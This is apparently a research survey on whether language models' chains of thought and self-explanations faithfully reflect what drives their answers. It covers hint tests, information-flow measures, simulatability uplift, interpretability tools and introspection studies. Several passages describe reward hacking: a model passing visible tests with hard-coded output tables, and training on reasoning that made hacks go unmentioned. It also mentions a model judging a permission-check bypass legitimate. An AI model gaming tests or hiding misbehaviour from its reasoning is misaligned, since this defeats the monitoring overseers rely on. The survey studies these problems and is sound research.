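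Their best evidence comes from swapping rationales between prompts. Let *x* be the plain prompt and *x<sub>h</sub>* the prompt with the hint, and let *c* and *c<sub>h</sub>* be the rationales the model wrote for each. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

with both differences averaged over questions. The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the old rationale. The indirect effect leaves the hint out but inserts the rationale that the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10%, which rises to 30% with the hint alone and to 45% with the new rationale alone. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect 35.

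With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the rationales did not mention the professor. The hint therefore influenced the answers partly through the text of the rationales, and in some cases this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

This rules out one version of the rival explanation but not another, in which the hint led the model to write an argument for B and that argument then helped produce the answer B. Any persuasive argument for B would probably raise the probability of B when pasted into a fresh prompt. Under this version, the rationale would be part of the cause but would still mislead a reader about why the model argued for B.

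Whether the omission matters depends on the contrast class. If someone asks why the model chose B rather than the C it would have chosen without the hint, a rationale that omits the hint does not answer the question, because the hint is the difference between the two cases. If they ask why the model chose B rather than D, the steps in the rationale may be a good answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint does not make every step false. They do not claim that all rationales are faithful, and they recommend using the hint test alongside other measures.

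### Measuring whether the answer goes through the text

A different approach drops the search for mentions and measures whether information reaches the answer through the rationale. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three requirements for a prompt *P*, a chain of thought *C* and an answer *A*:

$$H(A \mid C) \text{ is low}, \qquad I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0, \qquad A \text{ depends causally on } C$$

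A rationale is sufficient if someone who has read it is left with little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer once the rationale is known. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer. A rationale can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a model could write a careful argument that leaves any reader with little doubt that the answer is B, yet take its own answer straight from the prompt, so the rationale would be sufficient but not necessary.

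The researchers estimate sufficiency from how uncertain a separate model is about the answer when given the rationale. For completeness and necessity, one method blocks the answer's access to the prompt or to the rationale and measures how much the model's probabilities change. Another uses gradients, as some attributions do, to compare the answer's sensitivity to the words of the prompt with its sensitivity to those of the rationale.

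One check of these measures compared two models on cases in which a hint had changed the answer. As judged by four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, against 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The uncertainty and gradient measures also favoured Qwen3-8B, but the measure of necessity that blocks access to the rationale showed a clear difference in the wrong direction. Because a measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly by luck, the check is better at exposing bad measures than at confirming good ones. It also relies again on judged acknowledgement of a hint as the standard of comparison.

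A rationale steered by a hint can also meet the requirements. A hint might lead a model to write a full argument for B, which the model then reads before answering B. The text determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the text would change the answer, so all three requirements hold even though the rationale doesn't mention the hint. They rule out an answer that bypassed the text, but something unmentioned could still have shaped the text.

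The same study found that ordinary training can make a model less likely to disclose the hints it follows. Jia and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems without hints, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. When they later planted wrong hints, the longer the model had trained, the less often it mentioned the hints it followed. With a modified method, in which only the rationale's part of the text directly shaped the model's weights, about 90% of the rationales kept some trace of the hint when the model followed one. The model still followed wrong hints about as often as before, but a reader had a better chance of noticing when it did.

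In another experiment, a model had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It learned to write tables of the expected outputs, which passed the tests without fixing the code. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never mentioned the tables.

### Training that reaches the reasoning

Such shortcuts are called reward hacks because they earn the reward without doing the intended task. Developers can penalise them, but if the penalty also depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

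*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that analyses a small training run in which the training acted on the written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. The three published figures have different denominators.

| What Google measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Their frequency at the start | Down 61% |
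| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Their frequency at the start | Up 26% |
| Hacks that the reasoning did not mention | All hacks at that stage | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The share of hacks that the model disclosed fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative fall of about 28%, not 61%. The 36.4% is the share of hacks left undisclosed at the end, not the share of tasks on which the model hacked. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them undisclosed, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them undisclosed.

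Google also did a similar run after engineers had hidden the reasoning from the training signal, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence, though from only one pair of small runs, that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the other run, because training alone would be expected to reduce mentions in both.

The change matters to anyone who treats clean reasoning as a sign of good conduct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of every 1,000 solutions are hacks and that the reasoning behind 99% of the honest solutions doesn't mention hacking. The rates of silent hacking are from Google.

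| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions with no mention | 792 | 792 |
| Hacks with no mention | 22 | 73 |
| Share of silent solutions that are hacks | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Odds by which silence favours honesty | 8.8 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Odds by which a mention favours hacking | 89 to 1 | 64 to 1 |

At the end of training, a mention is still strong evidence of a hack, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honesty than before. An observer who counted only mentions would see disclosed hacks fall from 178 to 127 and might conclude that the training was working, even though the model hacked just as often.

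Developers can also train on the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed.

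## Judging an explanation by the predictions it improves

When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them, the language model Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its chain of thought, it gave the show's popularity as a reason. If that was the main reason, the model should pick the show wherever it appears in the list. The show was originally first. When Karvonen and colleagues moved it to the end, Qwen3-8B picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the show's position affected the choice much more than its popularity did.

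Nobody had to decide whether the rationale "mentioned" the true cause, the question on which Young's classifiers disagreed. The researchers only had to work out what the rationale implied about an edited prompt and then run that prompt. Counterfactual simulatability turns this into a general test. A simulator, who may be a person or another model, sees an input and the model's response and predicts how the model will respond to an edited input. The simulator does this with and without the explanation, and the difference in score is the uplift:

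$$\text{uplift} = S(\text{with explanation}) - S(\text{without explanation})$$

Uplift is connected to what an explanation excludes, because a simulator can assign more probability to one outcome only by assigning less to the others. Suppose a simulator estimates the probability that Qwen3-8B will drop *Phineas and Ferb* when the show moves to the end of the list, and its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The probabilities below are invented.

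| Explanation given to the simulator | Probability that the model drops the show | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | |
| "It picked the show because of its training data" | 50% | 0 |
| "It picked the show because the show was a big hit" | 10% | −1.61 |
| "It prefers shows at the top of the list" | 90% | +0.59 |

The explanation from training data rules out nothing, so it has no effect on predictions. The other two each rule out something, but only the one about the list rules out an outcome that did not occur. Uplift is therefore higher for explanations that correctly rule out alternatives and lower for bold but false ones.

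How much an explanation improves predictions also depends on what the simulator could already predict. A simulator that already accounted for the model's habit and gave a probability of 90% would predict no better with the correct explanation. The choice of edits also matters, because they are the contrast class. If every edit changed the request's wording but not the list, the explanations from fame and from position would probably do equally well.

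### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this way of testing language models' explanations. It centres on the mental model that a person forms after reading an explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked whether dolphins swim and answers yes, explaining that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would infer that the model will also answer yes for starfish. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

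The explanation about aquatic animals gives no guidance on whether the model will say that eagles can fly. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* calls such inputs unsimulatable and leaves them out of the scoring. For the rest, let *h<sub>e</sub>(x′)* be the answer that the reader infers from explanation *e* for the input *x′*, and let *M(x′)* be the model's actual answer. Then

$$\text{precision} = P\big(M(x') = h_e(x')\big) \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(x', x'')\big]$$

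where *α* measures how similar two simulatable inputs are. Precision is the share of the reader's inferences that are correct. Generality is high if the explanation applies to many different kinds of input. "Dolphins swim with their tails" might have perfect precision, but it applies only to questions about dolphins, which are much alike, so its generality would be low. "All aquatic animals swim" covers more inputs and can be wrong about more of them.

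Neither measure captures how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions. Suppose a model answers yes to 80% of the test questions. The explanation "I say yes to everything" would have a precision of 0.8 and apply to every question, but a reader who always guessed yes would do equally well without it. The original test did not compare predictions made with and without the explanation, because its simulators always saw it.

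### Summaries and medical advice

A yes-or-no answer is easy to predict, but nobody could predict the exact wording of a news summary. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore ask only whether an explanation narrows the possible outputs. If a model explains that its summary should include the key event, a reader given a report on an Olympic opening ceremony can expect the model's summary to mention the ceremony. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into units, such as "key event" and "quotations", and counted how many of them appeared in the model's output for a new document.

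When people checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations in this way, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. One new detail can change medical advice a great deal. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up more thoroughly, but if the same person mentions taking a high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it. An explanation of the first answer may not help anyone predict the second.

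The scores for the medical and summary explanations are not fully comparable. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the summary explanations. The summary explanations were also more general, partly because the model was told not to mention any details of the article. Their high precision is hard to interpret without a no-explanation baseline, because most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event whether or not the model had said so.

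### Human and model simulators

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included the missing baseline by having simulators predict a model's answers to follow-up questions first without its explanation and then with it. The original questions were yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Hong and Roth made the follow-ups in seven ways. Some came from language models, while others changed one thing, such as replacing "all" with "some".

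Explanations raised a weaker model simulator's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger simulator had less to gain because it was already more accurate without explanations. On follow-ups that added background facts, for example, it was right 63% of the time without them, compared with 41% for the weaker one. The simulators could also decline to guess, so some of the gain may have come from guessing more often rather than more accurately.

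People gained much less. The accuracy of 28 volunteers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be chance. Their average confidence, on a 1 to 5 scale, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. A large rise in confidence with little gain in accuracy is what one would expect from explanations that are more plausible than informative.

The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had left out. Some explanations misled volunteers because they were, in Hong and Roth's words, "persuasive but not diagnostic". One volunteer first predicted the model's answer correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police officers to be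 in danger.

These results also cast doubt on using models in place of human simulators. On the questions that people answered, the model simulator's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. An uplift of 0.15 for a model is therefore weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

### Attributions against rationales

Uplift puts very different kinds of explanation on one scale. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Hong and Roth computed attributions by altering parts of the passage and measuring how the answer changed. They then either put the highest-scoring word or sentence into a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence…",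 or had a language model rewrite the evidence more fluently. The table shows the uplift in percentage points, counting only exact matches as correct.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reasons written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
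| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A whole sentence or a chain of thought improved the simulator's predictions a lot, but a single word did not help, and neither did fluency. The choice of sentence mattered, since a random one from the passage improved predictions by only 4.5 points for Llama. The gain also depended on the simulator. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, Llama's chains of thought still improved predictions by 17.9 points, but the highest-scoring sentence improved them by only 3.9.

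A chain of thought can improve predictions of a model's answers without revealing much about how that model works. Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's chains of thought gave an average uplift of 18.2 points for the other two models, compared with 20.3 points from those models' own chains of thought. So about 90% of the benefit for those two models was available from a model that played no part in producing their answers.

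Most of the uplift must therefore have come from information about the task. The simulation prompts that Hong and Roth print contain the questions and the first answer but not the passage, which would explain why quoting the passage helped so much. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and with it GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. A simulator given the passage could have got this information without the chain of thought.

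An explanation can thus improve predictions without ruling out anything about the specific model. To find out how much it reveals about that model, researchers should compare it both with no explanation and with another model's explanation of the same case.

### A test built from unexpected behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on planted hints or on questions from a textbook. Their automated system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for strange behaviour in ordinary use and then finds out which edits change it. It produced both the *Phineas and Ferb* case and the one about randomNum. The system works in four steps:

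1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes, and the model answers each edited prompt another 30 times. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after the edit.
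4. A judge reads the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation. Only well-supported investigations go forward.

The investigator's explanations are often convincing, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many to be partly wrong, so they do not use them as the standard. They instead turn the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change the rate of this behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between the cut-offs protects against chance, because the measured rate of a behaviour that really occurs half the time will typically be off by about 9 points in a batch of 30 responses.

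The false claims are not easy to spot, because each describes an edit that the investigator thought might work. They serve the same purpose as the hard negatives used to test feature labels. The researchers withhold each edit's result from the model that describes the edit, so that the description doesn't give the answer away. An investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigator and judge, so the researchers could run more than a thousand on each model. For Gemma-3-27B, they began with 4,433 claims and kept 1,294 after removing those with vague causes, results that did not recur, or edits that changed several things at once.

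### Three tools and no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues then used these claims to test three tools that interpret a model's activations. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what they represent at a certain word. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, described the activations at chosen words. The third, a sparse autoencoder, listed the labels of the most active features at those words.

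A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and gave the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could use one of the tools up to five times. It could read activations but not alter them or the prompt, because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The table shows the results for Gemma as the chance that the predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1.

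| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers allowed more tool calls or restored the claims they had removed. They also had another model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools, without success.

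The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The descriptions had made it more likely to reject any claim, without helping it tell true claims from false ones.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for themselves, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped using it when the researchers changed that default. Opus identified the default in the transcript and gave the correct claim a probability of 56%. The autoencoder's descriptions, however, were about listing famous streamers. Since xqc is one, Opus concluded that Gemma had produced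 the name without taking it from the prompt, and lowered the probability to 32%.

The descriptions did help in other cases. Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of computer-generated code, `*&a5`, as a trick to prevent the compiler from optimising the program. Opus first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code, but dropped this explanation because the descriptions of Gemma's activations repeatedly mentioned preventing optimisation and never mentioned the surrounding code. This was correct, because Gemma made the same mistake when it was given the fragment alone.

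The tools rarely supplied the link between cause and effect. Karvonen and colleagues searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for an explicit statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Among 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, they found such a statement for only three (0.6%). Looser hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. By itself, such a hint would multiply the odds that a claim is true by about 1.6. But the transcript usually contained the same hint, and adding the hints to the transcript-based predictions improved the score by only 0.001.

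### Hidden words and visible causes

The same kinds of tools have worked well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and ask an investigator to find it. One model has learned to keep a particular word secret. Investigators can find the word by reading the model's activations just as it begins to reply and looking for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation.

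This works because the conversation does not contain the secret word, so someone who reads only the transcript is unlikely to find it. In CHIVE's cases, the predictor can already see the cause in the prompt, along with many other possible causes, and the tool would have to pick out the right one. A list of the concepts in the model's activations can reveal an unexpected word, but it is much less useful for showing which of several expected words caused the behaviour. The two results are therefore compatible, and success in an auditing game is poor evidence that a tool can explain ordinary behaviour.

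Karvonen and colleagues describe several limits to their result. They tested only tools that read activations, so methods that trace a network's circuits might do better. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score, because some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the edit. Most of the behaviour was also fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and models may represent more sophisticated behaviour, such as deceiving a grader, in a way that is easier to read. Finally, anyone who can run the model can test the study's edits directly, so people need a tool only when no clean experiment is available, for example to find out whether a model misbehaved less because it suspected a test.

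In their summary of the study, the researchers discuss the implications for Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. These sometimes use such tools to support statements about what a model believed, such as that it considered bypassing a permission check legitimate. Such a statement is reassuring only if it implies that the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. That is a claim about an edited situation, much like the ones on which the tools gave no uplift. The researchers still think the tools can provide evidence about internal states, but they recommend treating causal claims based on them as "suggestive evidence" until better results appear. They also suggest that system cards separate what only the tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

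### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A simulator that can do the task itself may not need an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied tests in which a language model predicts how a classifier will label new texts, such as film reviews or short biographies. The simulator first sees examples of the classifier's decisions, with or without explanations. The paper compares attributions, written rationales, and word lists describing the classifier's internal features.

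Half of the test texts were chosen because the classifier got them wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would agree with it only 50% of the time. Yet simulators given only the task and the class names agreed with it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

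Explanations did little to improve the simulators' predictions. For three of the four simulators, feature-based explanations raised the score by only about one to three points, and other kinds helped less. For the weakest simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, most explanations lowered the score. On film reviews from IMDb, with no guidance beyond the class names, the simulators gave the review's true label more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier only about half the time, because they were judging the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

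As a result, the test could fail to separate a sensible explanation from a strange one. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 0.712 on average. The simulators may have ignored the explanations, or the explanations may have contained little that was new to them. Either way, a low uplift on an easy task is weak evidence of how good an explanation is.

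### When the explanation gives away the label

One way to stop a simulator from solving the task is to hide the class names. If the labels are "Class 0" and "Class 1", knowing that a biography describes a surgeon is not enough to predict the label. The simulator has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations.

Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. They invented an explanation that consists only of the predicted class's name, such as "surgeon" for a biography the classifier labels "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier decides, and when the class names were visible, it changed the average score by only 0.002. When the names were hidden, it had the highest score, 0.138 above having no explanation and 0.022 above the best real method. The simulator could learn from it that "Class 0" meant "surgeon" and then classify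 the biographies itself.

Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because a simulator could also work out the key from "scalpel" or "operating theatre". This complicates the criterion that good explanations rule out alternatives. The word "surgeon" correctly ruled out other meanings of a label that the researchers had hidden, rather than other ways the classifier might behave.

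Poché and colleagues recommend several changes:

- Include more of the model's mistakes in the test. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a simulator that solves the task perfectly scores 90% without an explanation, which leaves at most 10 points to gain. If half of the test cases are mistakes, there are 50 points to gain.
- Add an explanation that only leaks the label, and be suspicious of any method that cannot beat it.
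- Use tasks that are new or hard for the simulator. Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.
- Try several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test often enough to get stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.

Scores from tests made up mainly of mistakes don't measure how much an explanation would help someone in ordinary use, where mistakes may be rare. The evidence for the shortcuts comes from simulators with at most 15 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task on their own.

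CHIVE avoids the worst of these problems. The correct range of randomNum does not reveal whether renaming the parameters will stop Gemma from getting the range wrong, and there are no hidden labels to leak. But its predictors also did well from the transcript alone, scoring about 0.81. To check whether this had left too little room for the tools to improve the score, Karvonen and colleagues ran a version in which Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, and looked separately at the claims for which the transcript-only predictions were uncertain. The transcript-only score on those claims was lower, at 0.78 instead of 0.87, but the tools still gave no uplift.

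## Models' reports about themselves

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but when the experimenters asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned its position. Qwen3-8B similarly picked *Phineas and Ferb* from the top of the list and gave the show's popularity as its reason.

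Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an onlooker would. Later experiments on "choice blindness" fit this view. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the swap, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

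A similar rival explanation for a model's self-report is that the model writes only what an outside observer would guess from the same transcript. A model that can report accurately where the observer would guess wrong has privileged access, meaning it can use information about itself that outside observers cannot get.

### The cross-training test

The standard test for privileged access gives an outsider the same evidence as the model. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran it as follows:

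1. They trained a model, say Llama 3.1 70B, to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as "If you had to continue this list of animals, what would be the second character of your answer?"
2. They recorded how the trained Llama behaved on many prompts.
3. They trained GPT-4o to answer the same kinds of question about Llama.
4. Both models predicted Llama's behaviour on new tasks, without writing out any reasoning.

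Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The models trained to predict themselves also gave better estimates of how likely their second and third most common answers were, although the training data contained only the most common one.

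Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would write and then reading off the second character of that text. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When they had to predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer.

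The same paper contains a negative result that matters more for explanations. The researchers tested how well models could predict whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, but GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate. Later papers summarise the study differently because they cite different results, each accurately. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites it as evidence of privileged access, and Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding none for hints.

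*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to the test itself because two models with different training data may differ in ways that give one of them an advantage without any introspection. Testing in both directions shows that neither model is simply the better predictor, but each model still starts with its own habits, which the other has to learn from examples. If this head start is the whole advantage, a closely related model should predict the model's behaviour almost as well as the model itself does.

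### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time when predicting its own answers, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data. Before training, Qwen3-8B was right only 8.9% of the time, mainly because it hardly ever predicted a change.

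Li and colleagues ran another experiment that is relevant to the objection about relatives. They gave models the pattern of activations for a feature inside Llama 3.1 8B and had them describe what the feature responds to. A language model graded the descriptions out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues conclude that explainers do better when their activations resemble the target's. So whatever access Llama 3.1 had in this task was not private, because its predecessor had it too.

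Training a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effect of removing a cue, using answers collected before the training. They also penalised it for departing from its earlier behaviour. Its behaviour still changed a little, so some of the training answers became out of date. In those cases, its predictions matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements about the user and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

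In a stronger version of the experiment, the researchers also taught the model to answer nonsense questions that no model could have had opinions about, and gave it no explanations of those answers. It predicted the effect of removing the hint on 90.5% of these questions. A copy that had never seen the nonsense questions predicted the first model's behaviour at chance. The first model could not have got this information from the explanations it had trained on. The experiment shows that reports can keep up with changes in a model. It does not show whether they can be more accurate than a well-informed observer's predictions, because no outsider received examples of the new behaviour. Each model also learned only one kind of cue.

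Karvonen and colleagues tried a much wider range of edits. They used CHIVE's claims, such as that renaming two parameters would change Gemma's answer, to train models to answer yes or no to such claims about themselves. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. They then tested the models on hints, which the training had not specifically targeted. The first figure in each cell of the table is how often the model said the hint had mattered when it had, and the second is how often it said so when it had not.

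| Model and kind of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's moral opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice cues | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's moral opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple-choice cues | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to nearly everything, so its answers did not discriminate between hints that mattered and those that did not. Training helped in all four rows, but Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and was given only the transcript, did better overall in three of them. The trained models roughly equalled Opus on new claims from CHIVE, including some based on transcripts from an automated tool that probes models for bad behaviour.

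The cross-training test supported the same conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then trained both models on the same number of claims about Llama. In each case, the other model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself. Training did improve the models' predictions, but what they learned was available to anyone with the same data.

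Free-text explanations were less successful. The researchers also trained the models to write a report listing the causes of a behaviour and the experiments that would demonstrate them. As an earlier section described, these reports helped weak simulators and misled strong ones. The hint tests suggest why. After this training, Qwen3-8B named the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and 82% of those where it had not, so it had learned to name the hint but not to tell when the hint had mattered. Qwen3.5-397B did better, with 61% and 31%. For multiple-choice cues, Qwen3.5-397B's rates went from 38% and 3% before training to 70% and 29% after. It caught more of the real influences, but its naming a cue became much weaker evidence that the cue had mattered.

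### Self-explanations against an outsider's

The best evidence in favour of untrained self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The paper adjusts uplift for how much room there was to improve. If a simulator's accuracy is Acc<sub>without</sub> without the explanation and Acc<sub>with</sub> with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

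An improvement from 60% to 70% gives a score of 0.25, because it removes a quarter of the errors. An improvement from 90% to 95% gives 0.5. The score is negative if the explanation makes predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Each follow-up case was a real or realistic record that differed from the original in at most two details. Five other models predicted the decisions across 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations made these predictions more accurate for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

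Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures, which implies it would never swerve when the numbers are equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

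To test for privileged access, they replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with an outsider's | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

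Self-explanations did better than an outsider's explanations in every family. They did slightly better even for the Gemma models, which write no reasoning before answering and so could not have gained an advantage from reading it, as some other models might have. The explanations therefore contain some information specific to the model, but only a small amount, since the outsider's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit.

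Each of these outsiders also knew only the model's answer to one question and had no training on its other decisions. If Claude usually gives more weight to a patient's age than Gemini does, Claude's explanations of its own decisions may reflect that, while Gemini's explanations of them may not. An outsider that had studied a few thousand of Claude's decisions could perhaps learn the same thing. The result therefore shows that a model's explanations are better than an outsider's guess from a single transcript, but they may be no better than a guess by an observer who knows the model well.

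### What would have changed the answer

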